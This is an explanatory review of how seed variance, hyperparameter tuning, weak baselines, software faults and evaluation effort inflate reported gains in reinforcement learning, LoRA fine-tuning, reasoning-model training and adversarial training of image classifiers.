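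Henderson and colleagues also ran TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms. A t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if there is no real difference.

This p-value makes the result look rarer than it was. There are only 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so even the most lopsided split would come up by chance 0.8 percent of the time. A single split also can't show how often such differences arise by chance.

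Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often statistical tests find a false difference between two groups of DDPG runs. They repeatedly drew both groups from the same 42 runs of the algorithm. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, found a false difference slightly more than 5 percent of the time. A bootstrap test, which resamples the observed scores, did so about 10 percent of the time. If two equally good methods are compared on ten tasks, even a test with a 5 percent error rate has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one false difference.

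Small samples also miss real differences. A test's statistical power is its probability of detecting a true difference of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent power at a 5 percent significance level. The number of seeds this takes follows from the standard error of the difference, which is σ√(2/n) for n seeds per method and a standard deviation of σ:

1. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors.
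2. The observed gap varies around the true gap, Δ. For it to clear the threshold 80 percent of the time, Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold.
3. This gives Δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n), or n ≈ 15.7 × σ²/Δ².

If runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points and the true difference is 1 point, then n is 15.7 × 4, or about 63 seeds per method. Detecting a half-point difference would take four times as many.

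With five seeds per method, a study would have only about a 12 percent chance of detecting the 1-point difference. The observed gap would have to be at least 2.5 points to count as significant, so any study that detected the difference would overestimate it by a factor of at least 2.5.

Colas and colleagues applied this reasoning to two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah. With five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, and the difference was not significant under Welch's test. They calculated that the test had a 51 percent chance of missing a gap of that size with five runs each, and a 19 percent chance with ten. With ten runs each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the p-value was 0.0037.

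The calculation's main weakness is that researchers have to estimate σ from a few early runs. In one example from Colas and colleagues, underestimating σ by 40 percent leads to choosing 7 seeds when 17 are needed. They recommend using at least 20 runs to estimate σ, and then using more seeds than the formula gives.

Yes-or-no measures, such as whether a run learns the task, can need far more seeds than other measures because each run gives little information. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares agents with and without a memory in small grid worlds. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that learn the task would take 93 seeds, and a 5-point difference would take 369. Having too few test maps also limits how well the results predict performance on new maps, and extra seeds can't fix that. Training language models with reinforcement learning can require many seeds too. *What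 Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that confirming a 2-point gain takes about 99 seeds per method.

### Published leads on Atari and other benchmarks

Most deep reinforcement-learning papers report only 3 to 10 runs per task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined how this affects the ranking of algorithms. They focused on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which an agent gets two to three hours of play per game. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and an average human is 1. They ran five algorithms 100 times on every game, then drew smaller samples of those runs to measure how much the results would have varied with fewer runs.

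Papers usually reported the median score across games. It varied so much that reliable comparisons would often have needed 50 to 100 runs, and it wouldn't change if an agent scored zero on nearly half the games. The mean, in contrast, can depend heavily on a single game. On a related benchmark with 55 games, two algorithms scored above 50 on one game, and that game alone added more than 0.9 to each algorithm's mean.

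Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) instead, which is the average of the middle half of the scores, pooled across all runs and games. For the invented scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 1.2 and 10, the mean is 1.66, the median is 0.4, and the IQM, the average of the middle four, is 0.5.

They also recommend a confidence interval, calculated by resampling the runs separately within each game. On Atari 100k, ten runs per game were enough for a reliable interval. Colas and colleagues advise against resampling with fewer than 20 runs, but they were considering one task at a time, whereas ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores.

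Several published leads did not hold up, including a series involving Rainbow, an older Atari algorithm. According to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), the developers of SimPLe reported beating Rainbow on Atari 100k, but other researchers then tuned Rainbow properly and found that the tuned version, known as DER, was much stronger. Later papers reported that two more algorithms, OTR and CURL, beat DER.

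With 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues found that DER may in fact be better than OTR, and strong evidence that it is better than CURL. CURL's published score came from a protocol similar to reporting the best result during training, while DER's came from the end of training. When they scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result.

Other leads became uncertain rather than reversing. On the longer Atari benchmark, M-IQN's reported advantage over Rainbow was small compared with the uncertainty. C51, which researchers had considered much better than DQN, had results that overlapped substantially with DQN's once DQN used the Adam optimizer. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, UCB-DrAC had a 40 to 50 percent chance of beating PLR on a randomly chosen game, although its developers had reported an improvement over PLR. In the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement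 tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had supposedly beaten.

Because the IQM leaves out the lowest quarter of scores, it can hide how badly an agent fails on its hardest games. Agarwal and colleagues suggest also reporting the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target such as human performance. On the longer Atari benchmark, the algorithms ranked differently under different summaries, so a single leaderboard leaves out information that some users need.

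### Tuning seeds and test seeds

Someone tuning an agent also has to choose seeds for the trials, and a setting can do well on those seeds by luck but badly when the agent is trained again with new ones. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) call the seeds used during the search "tuning seeds" and those reserved for the final evaluation "test seeds".

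In one experiment, they tuned PPO on Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part arm. They compared random search with DEHB, a more elaborate method that gives promising settings longer training runs. Each search had a budget equivalent to ten full runs, and they repeated it five times. Lower scores are better:

| Search method | Tuning seeds | Score on tuning seeds | Score on test seeds |
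|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 1 | 70.6 | 341.3 |
| DEHB | 3 | 76.2 | 381.1 |
| DEHB | 5 | 79.3 | 465.1 |
| Random search | 1 | 77.8 | 136.8 |
| Random search | 3 | 88.2 | 98.8 |
| Random search | 5 | 89.2 | 116.8 |

DEHB did better than random search on the tuning seeds but much worse on the test seeds. This doesn't mean random search is generally the better choice, because the test scores varied widely between repeats, and DEHB gave the best results on new seeds in harder tasks with larger budgets. Using more tuning seeds helped random search up to a point but didn't help DEHB here.

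The table also shows why both methods in a comparison need fresh test seeds. Suppose a researcher reports a new method's score on its tuning seeds and a baseline's score on new ones. Even if the two methods were identical, the first could score 70.6 and the second 341.3. A researcher can make this mistake without intending to mislead, by reporting the best trial from tuning the new method but running the baseline afresh with published settings. Readers usually can't check, because papers rarely list the tuning seeds.

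Eimer and colleagues recommend giving every method the same tuning budget and testing them all on the same seeds, none of which were used for tuning. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) comes close to this standard. Each method had 30 tuning trials with 20 seeds per trial, and final scores used 100 new seeds on three tasks and 50 on a fourth. Tuning therefore took up to 600 training runs per method and task, which is practical only when training takes little compute.

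### Methods that need tuning for each task

Reinforcement-learning algorithms have gained many hyperparameters over time. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) counted 16 for DQN and 25 for Rainbow in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* that researchers typically copy hyperparameter values from earlier methods or tune them for the new one. That can leave a baseline with settings meant for a different task.

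Adkins and colleagues measure how much an algorithm depends on tuning for each task:

sensitivity = average score with the best setting for each task − average score with the best single setting for all tasks

They applied this to PPO and several variants on five simulated movement tasks, trying 625 settings with 200 runs for each combination of algorithm, task and setting. Three of the variants rescale the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same situation. All three scored higher than plain PPO when tuned for each task, but they were also more sensitive.

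For two of them, sensitivity rose by more than the tuned score, so by the formula their best single setting must have scored lower than PPO's. Someone who tunes for every task would rank these variants above plain PPO, but someone who needs one setting for all five tasks would rank them below it. This conclusion depends somewhat on the grid, which had only five values per hyperparameter, with learning rates a factor of ten apart. A better single setting could lie between the values tested.

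Tuning for each dataset also changed rankings in Omi and colleagues' study of agents that learn from recorded data. They compared their tuned models with the original code, run with recommended or published settings, on 49 datasets. The algorithm IQL ranked below BCQ with the original settings but above it after tuning. Simple imitation of the recorded actions, which earlier leaderboards often placed near the bottom, rose to around the middle on continuous-control tasks. On Atari games, imitating only the best recordings ranked first.

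Reporting scores at several tuning budgets shows how much a method's performance depends on tuning. In *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a new method called BGP had an expected success rate of 65 percent on a maze task after one tuning trial and 80 percent after 35. The best of three tuned baselines reached 53 percent. BGP's lead on this task therefore doesn't depend on a long search. However, its developers chose the 60 candidate settings, probably drawing on earlier experience with the method.

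## Language-model fine-tuning: learning rates and misreported baselines

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model further on a smaller dataset, usually to improve it at one kind of task. Several new fine-tuning methods no longer beat the standard ones after other researchers tuned the learning rate, scored the starting model correctly or fixed a bug in the training software.

### LoRA and its variants

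Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the pretrained weights and trains two small matrices alongside each large one. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, the fine-tuned model uses

W + (α/r) B A

Here B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and α controls the size of the change. The rank r is small. If m and n are both 4,096 and r is 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so their product is zero and training begins exactly at the pretrained model.

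Full fine-tuning still does better on some hard tasks, and researchers have proposed many LoRA variants to close the gap. PiSSA initializes A and B from the directions in which W stretches its input most. LoRA-GA initializes them from the gradient of W, so that the first training step resembles one of full fine-tuning. DoRA trains the size and direction of the weights separately.

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, cite a reported 37.2 percent improvement for DoRA on commonsense reasoning and a further 40 percent for a later variant, LoFT. Of the 64 papers on LoRA variants that they checked, 46 used a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

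### Rerunning the variants at many learning rates

Lee and colleagues compared plain LoRA with nine variants, trying up to 16 learning rates for each. On a 600-million-parameter model, the best mathematics scores of all ten methods, averaged over three runs, were within 0.84 points of one another. On three larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, they tested only four of the variants. The best and worst methods there differed by at most 1.81 points at the rank they used for the main comparison.

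The methods reached these similar scores at very different learning rates. On Gemma-3-1B, with batches of 64, PiSSA scored 13.7 percent and plain LoRA 9.1 percent at a learning rate of 0.00002. At about 0.001, PiSSA scored 15.5 percent and plain LoRA 19.8 percent. Their best scores were 20.7 and 20.5 percent. The small differences that remained also depended on the rank. PiSSA trailed plain LoRA by up to 1.67 points at ranks of 32 and below, and led by 0.33 points at 256.

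He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, found the same pattern in a larger set of variants. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 worked mathematics problems and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. These are the scores for plain LoRA and LoRA-GA, in percent:

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | LoRA-GA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 52.8 | 64.1 |
| 0.00001 | 64.4 | 70.4 |
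| 0.00005 | 70.1 | 72.0 |
| 0.0001 | 73.2 | 72.0 |
| 0.0005 | 75.5 | 64.2 |
| 0.001 | 72.1 | 48.5 |

LoRA-GA beats plain LoRA by 11 points when both use a learning rate of 0.000001, but plain LoRA wins by 3.5 points when each method uses its best learning rate.

Only two variants, LoRA+ and RandLoRA, had a higher best score than plain LoRA on GSM8K, each by 0.08 points. The study's text says plain LoRA scored best at a learning rate of 0.0001, but its results table gives 0.0005. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score near 75 percent has a sampling error of about 1.2 points. He and colleagues also ran one seed per setting, so the order of the leading methods is uncertain.

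Six variants also had their best GSM8K score at 0.001, the highest learning rate in the search, so the study may underrate them. He et al. searched learning rates up to 0.005 on image classification. Two of the six, HiRA and DeLoRA, came within 0.2 points of plain LoRA's best average there and were still improving at 0.005.

Other shared settings can distort the comparison. Turning on dropout cut LoRA-GA's score from 72.0 to 51.3 percent but hardly affected most of the other methods. He and colleagues therefore left dropout off in their main experiments.

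Some variants may still have a real advantage. Lee and colleagues did not test LoRA-One, but they point out that its developers reported a gain of about 2 percent after a thorough learning-rate search. In tests by He and colleagues, LoRA-One scored 0.8 points below plain LoRA on GSM8K, but they used only one seed, so this is weak evidence against it. A variant may also be useful for reasons other than accuracy, such as preserving more of the model's existing knowledge.

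### Why the best learning rates differ

He and colleagues attribute plain LoRA's poor scores at low learning rates to small gradients. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix. Then, leaving out the factor α/r:

- the gradient for B is G Aᵀ
- the gradient for A is Bᵀ G

Because plain LoRA starts with B at zero, A has no gradient at the first step and only B changes. LoRA-GA starts with both matrices nonzero, and its initial gradients are about 100 times larger. With a tiny learning rate and a limited number of steps, plain LoRA hardly moves from the pretrained model. A higher learning rate fixes this but makes LoRA-GA overshoot.

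Gradient size can't be the whole explanation, because He and colleagues trained with AdamW, which largely cancels the scale of the gradients. The starting values probably matter more directly. If a training step changes the matrices by δB and δA, their product changes by approximately

δB A + B δA

In plain LoRA, the second term is zero at the start of training, but in LoRA-GA both terms contribute, so an AdamW step of the same size can move the model's weights further.

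Lee and colleagues attribute the different learning rates to the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss along one direction is λθ²/2, where λ is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ, so θ reaches the minimum in one step if η = 1/λ and diverges if η > 2/λ. A method with ten times the curvature therefore needs about a tenth of the learning rate.

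At the start of training, PiSSA had about 10 times plain LoRA's curvature, and its best learning rate was 10 times lower. LoRA-GA had up to 100 times the curvature, but its best learning rate was only 18 times lower. In both cases, the method with higher curvature needed a lower learning rate, as the theory predicts. The formula can't be expected to give exact values, because the curvature changes during training and the formula describes plain gradient descent on a very simple loss.

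### Scoring a model on thirty questions

Researchers also fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, especially for mathematics. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more likely. The usual score is the percentage of test problems the model solves in one attempt.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much this score depends on the evaluation setup. They took nine finished models and varied the following settings:

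- **Random seed.** Scores on AIME'24, a set of competition problems, differed by up to 15 points across 20 seeds.
- **Sampling.** Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which excludes unlikely words, moved them by up to 8.
- **Hardware.** One model's AIME'24 score varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters, though some of this is probably sampling noise.
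- **Evaluation software.** One model scored 22.2 percent with one package and 17.7 percent with another. A second model scored the same with both.
- **Prompt and length limit.** Leaving out the expected chat format lowered the scores of instruction-tuned models, and so did cutting off long answers.

AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error to about 1.5 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for a test this small.

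AIME'24 has only 30 questions, and more runs can't make up for that. If the questions are a random sample of similar ones, one run at 28.7 percent has a standard error of √(0.287 × 0.713/30), or about 8.3 points. Variation between runs has a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Because variances add, the choice of questions contributes √(8.3² − 4.8²), or about 7 points, however many times the model answers them. Some of this error cancels when two models answer the same questions, but the rest still limits what a lead on AIME'24 implies about other problems.

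The seeds in this experiment affect only the answers of a finished model, so they leave out the variation between training runs.

### Which reported gains held up

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under one setup, with sampling settings tuned for each model. Several groups had started from R1-Distill-1.5B and trained it further with reinforcement learning:

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
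|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (start) | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They consider DeepScaleR the only one of these methods with a robust gain.

This verdict is a little harsh on FastCuRL. Hochlehnert and colleagues argue that the new models' scores lie within the range of the starting model's individual runs, but an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. FastCuRL leads by 7.6 points on AIME'24 and 4.7 points on AIME'25, each with a standard error of about 2.0. The AIME'25 result is weaker evidence but still suggests some improvement.

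Reinforcement learning helped more when researchers started from models without this earlier training. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 64.3 percent to between 76 and 80 percent. The developer's instruction-tuned version of that model scored 82.9 percent. Gains on AIME'24 often failed to carry over to AIME'25. A method called LIMR raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME'24 from 20.7 to 30.7 percent, but its score on AIME'25 fell from 8.7 to 7.8 percent. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as overfitting to AIME'24.

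Gains from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, were more consistent. OpenThinker-7B scored 30.5 percent on AIME'24 and 26.0 percent on AIME'25, while the model it started from scored 12.3 and 7.3 percent. But OpenThinker learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually learn from their own attempts, so the results don't show that SFT is better when both methods have the same help.

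### Starting models that scored too low

A training method also looks better than it is if researchers underestimate the model they started from. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (also an author of *A Sober Look*) reviewed seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. In most of them, the starting model's reported score was well below the official figure or the score from a standardized evaluation. In several, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly evaluated.

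One of the seven was *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when they assigned rewards at random. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, 24.6 with rewards for incorrect answers and 28.8 with rewards for correct answers. But they put the starting score at about 49 percent, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3 percent. From the higher starting score, the gain from random rewards would be about 6 points.

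That calculation is not a fair estimate of the gain either, because it combines scores from two evaluation setups, and a better prompt might raise the trained model's score too. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures without rerunning the trained models, so their review shows that the size of the gains is uncertain but does not show that the gains are zero. Settling the question would require scoring each model before and after training in the same well-chosen setup.

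Shao and colleagues say that random rewards bring out reasoning ability that certain models already have, and that the effect often fails to appear in other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Chandak and colleagues agree that the ability was already there, but argue that a better prompt, suitable sampling settings or a few worked examples could bring it out without any training.

### When random rewards help

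Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, but the training algorithm can still push the model in a consistent direction. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested this with a choice between two equally good actions. The model drifted toward the action it already preferred when trained with GRPO, a popular algorithm for reasoning models, but not when trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm. If a model's usual way of solving a problem is often right, a drift like GRPO's could raise its accuracy even with random rewards.

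Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the pretraining data included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the surprising gains mainly to this. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) also found signs of contamination. Qwen2.5-7B, when given the first 60 percent of a MATH-500 problem, completed the rest word for word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

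Wu and colleagues nevertheless argue that contamination is not the main cause. They propose that random rewards help when a model is already good at a task, which they measure by how often at least one of several attempts is correct. They trained both models with random and correct rewards and tested them on mathematics and logic tasks, including one called Operation, which defines new mathematical operations. Neither model could complete any Operation problem word for word. These are some of the scores, in percent:

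| Model and task | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Qwen, multi-step reasoning (BBH) | 45.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |

The gains on Operation are good evidence that random rewards can help without contamination. The evidence for the broader rule is more mixed, because random rewards still raised Qwen's score from 1.5 to 10.2 percent on a set of logic puzzles that Wu and colleagues classify as unfamiliar to it.

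The study may also have the baseline problem that Chandak and colleagues describe. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6 percent on MATH-500 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, higher than the 57.5 percent the study reported after training the model with random rewards. A low baseline is a less likely explanation for the gain on AMC'23, another set of competition problems. The two studies nearly agree on the starting score, at 31.0 and 30.0 percent, and random rewards raised it to 45.7 percent. Correct rewards did better than random ones for both models on every task Wu and colleagues tested.

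### Software faults that weakened a baseline

Researchers often train a reasoning model in two stages, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. Newer "mixed-policy" methods combine the two. LUFFY, for example, adds a stronger model's solutions to the model's own attempts during reinforcement learning. Several papers reported that these methods beat the two-stage approach.

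In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of this lead to two faults in the software used for the SFT baselines.

The more serious fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a batch is too large for the available memory, the software splits it into smaller pieces, adds up their gradients and then updates the model. With one memory-saving option turned on, DeepSpeed passed only the first piece's gradient to the optimizer, and training continued without an error message. If the software had split a batch of 64 examples into eight equal pieces, the update would have used only 8 of them.

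The other fault was in how a package called OpenRLHF averaged the loss. Suppose one piece has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1. The average over all tokens is 1.1, but OpenRLHF would average the two averages and get 1.5. Each token in the shorter piece would therefore count nine times as much as a token in the longer one.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the faults separately and together, then compared the results with SFT in verl, an independently written package. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each version and averaged its scores on six tests:

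| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 48.3 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

The close match between the repaired version and verl is strong evidence that the faults caused the low score. The mixed-policy models were trained in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, so the optimizer fault hurt only the baseline. Tuning the hyperparameters would not have removed this fault, but comparing the two packages revealed it because the faulty version had much smaller gradients.

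SRFT, a competing method, had a weak SFT baseline because its developers used a learning rate ten times lower than the other groups' and a batch twice as large. In Limozin and colleagues' rerun, SFT scored 48.3 percent with those settings and 53.8 percent with the other groups' settings. The higher score cut SRFT's lead over SFT from 7.6 to 2.1 points.

The corrected two-stage approach averaged 57.0 percent on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2 percent for SRFT, the best of the mixed-policy methods. SFT alone reached 52.2 percent. A shorter version, with 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500, reached 55.6 percent and used about half as much computation as LUFFY. But SRFT did better on science and general-knowledge tests, averaging 62.5 percent compared with 59.9 percent for the full two-stage approach.

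The lead was much larger on Llama-3.1-8B, with scores of 43.7 percent against 21.5 percent for the best mixed-policy method. That gap is harder to interpret because the figures for three of the five competing methods came from their own papers, which used a different prompt format.

Limozin and colleagues could not confirm the exact SFT setup behind two of the five methods, so they assumed those baselines had the same faults. They also tested mixed-policy training only as a replacement for the two-stage approach, so it might still improve a model that has already had correctly implemented SFT.

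## Adversarial training of image classifiers: the effect of early stopping

Small changes to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, can make a classifier mislabel it. Adversarial training is the most widely studied defense against them. Researchers have published many improved versions, but stopping the original version earlier or changing a routine setting produces much of the reported improvement.

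### Training on the worst small change

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce within set limits:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label, f is the classifier with parameters θ, and ℓ is the loss. The change to the image is δ, and Δ is the set of allowed changes. In the most common setting for CIFAR-10, called ℓ∞, each color value (from 0 to 255) can change by at most 8. The ℓ2 setting instead limits the overall size of the change.

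Finding the allowed change to an image that maximizes the loss would take far too long, so the software approximates it. It starts with a small change, adjusts it over several steps to raise the loss, and trims it whenever it exceeds the limits. It then updates the model on the altered image. Madry and colleagues established this version in 2017, and it is the usual baseline. With ten steps per image, this training takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

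Robust error is the percentage of test images that the model gets wrong when an attack can alter them within the limits. Robust accuracy is 100 percent minus robust error.

### Robust error rises late in training

In ordinary deep learning, test error usually keeps falling or levels off, so researchers train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. Robust test error dropped sharply just after the first cut in the learning rate and then climbed, even though robust error on the training images kept falling. These are some of their results, in percent:

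| Dataset and type of change | Lowest robust test error | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 62.7 | 85.5 |

Early stopping means saving the model from around the point in training when its robust error on held-out data is lowest. In the ℓ2 setting on CIFAR-10, it cut robust error from 31.1 to 28.4 percent. The rise in error after that point is worse when the attacker can make larger changes to the image, according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025).

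Early stopping also changed how the baseline compared with TRADES, a 2019 method that balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness. Its developers reported a robust error of 43.4 percent on CIFAR-10, which researchers saw as a substantial advance. When Rice and colleagues retrained TRADES, its robust error was 44.1 percent at the best checkpoint and 50.6 percent at the end of training. The published TRADES figure came from an early checkpoint, while Madry and colleagues had trained the baseline to the end. With early stopping, the baseline's robust error was 42.3 percent under the same attack, slightly better than TRADES.

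### Choosing the stopping point

Rice and colleagues chose these checkpoints by their test error, the same kind of test-set feedback that inflated scores in metric learning. They therefore repeated the experiment on a smaller network, holding out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for validation. The checkpoint chosen on those images had a robust test error of 46.9 percent, compared with 46.7 percent for the best checkpoint on the test set.

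A validation set this small has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. It can reveal a late rise of several points, but it can't reliably separate two methods half a point apart. Rice and colleagues did not report the same check for the larger network in the TRADES comparison. Test-set selection probably didn't favor the baseline much, since they say the TRADES result also relied on the best test checkpoint.

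They also tried other remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images. Without early stopping, none did as well as early stopping alone. Only combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labeled by another classifier gave a clear improvement, cutting robust error to 40.2 percent. That figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because it is the lowest value on a test curve that fluctuated by several percentage points.

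### Weight decay and the gaps between methods

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the training settings of 21 published methods. Four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Only two stopped training early.

These differences matter more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased the baseline's accuracy under a strong attack from 46.4 to 52.2 percent but hardly changed its accuracy on unaltered images. By comparison, the top four published methods that used no extra data were within 0.9 points of one another on a public leaderboard.

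The comparison between TRADES and the early-stopped baseline was also uneven. Rice and colleagues had used a weight decay of 0.0005 for the baseline, while the TRADES developers had used 0.0002. Pang and colleagues trained both methods with both values on the same type of network. These are the robust accuracies, in percent:

| Weight decay | Baseline | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.7 | 50.9 |
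| 0.0005 | 52.2 | 53.8 |

TRADES leads by about 2 points when both methods use the same weight decay. But the baseline with a weight decay of 0.0005 beats TRADES with 0.0002 by 1.3 points, and Rice and colleagues made this kind of comparison. Early stopping removed an unfair advantage for TRADES, but the difference in weight decay then probably favored the baseline.

TRADES's remaining lead is unlikely to be seed noise, since five TRADES runs with nearly the same settings had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. However, TRADES was about 2 points less accurate on unaltered images. With the higher weight decay, TRADES returned to first place on the leaderboard among methods without extra data.

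Other settings had effects of similar size. Quadrupling the batch size to 512 cut the baseline's robust accuracy from 56.6 to 50.2 percent under a weaker attack, but raising the learning rate in proportion brought it back to 55.5 percent. Adam and AdamW did about 6 points worse than SGD with momentum under the strong attack. Pang and colleagues report only one learning rate for each, so the result is weak evidence against adaptive optimizers.

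More computation doesn't necessarily help the baseline either. In *Fast is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) ran it with a learning-rate schedule and other techniques borrowed from a competition for fast training. It reached a robust accuracy of 50.7 percent in 69 minutes, compared with the 45.8 percent that Madry and colleagues had reported after almost 5,000 minutes. The networks differed, so the faster recipe may not explain the whole gain, but the new model was also tested against a stronger attack.

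### Evaluation effort as a second budget

Measuring robust accuracy exactly would require checking every allowed change to every test image, which is infeasible. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images on which it fails. A better attack might succeed on some of those images, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. It can only fall as the evaluator tries more steps, more starting points or more kinds of attack.

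The effort spent on the attack is a second budget, separate from the one for tuning the defense. Unlike too little tuning, which makes a method look worse than it is, too little effort on the attack makes a defense look better than it is. Stress tests of unlearned language models have the same problem. Developers can unintentionally overestimate their own defense by running a standard attack that doesn't suit it. For example, some defenses make the gradients that guide an attack uninformative but leave the classifier easy to fool by other means.

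In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack, an evaluation that doesn't need to be tuned for each defense. It combines four different attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients, and counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds. They applied it to 49 models from published papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, and more than 10 points lower for 13. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used their own attack, which needed much more computation.

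Re-evaluation with AutoAttack reversed some rankings. A 2019 defense by Wang and Zhang had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9 percent, almost 20 points above the 47.0 percent reported for Madry and colleagues' model. AutoAttack reduced these figures to 26.9 and 44.0 percent, respectively. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped model also lost almost 5 points, but at 53.4 percent it still ranked first among the CIFAR-10 models trained without extra data or pretraining.

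### What a standard evaluation fixes

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. Each ranking has a fixed dataset and a fixed set of allowed changes to the images, and the organizers run the evaluation themselves. They exclude three kinds of defense that standard attacks can't test reliably: classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, those that behave randomly, and those that solve an optimization problem for each image.

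A fixed evaluation can miss weaknesses, so RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model and lists the lowest accuracy found. AutoAttack gives a warning when its gradient-free attack finds noticeably more failures than its other attacks, which suggests that the model's gradients are misleading. One model that triggered this warning had a published robust accuracy of 52.4 percent. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5 percent, and repeating the gradient-free attack from more starting points reduced it to 7.4 percent.

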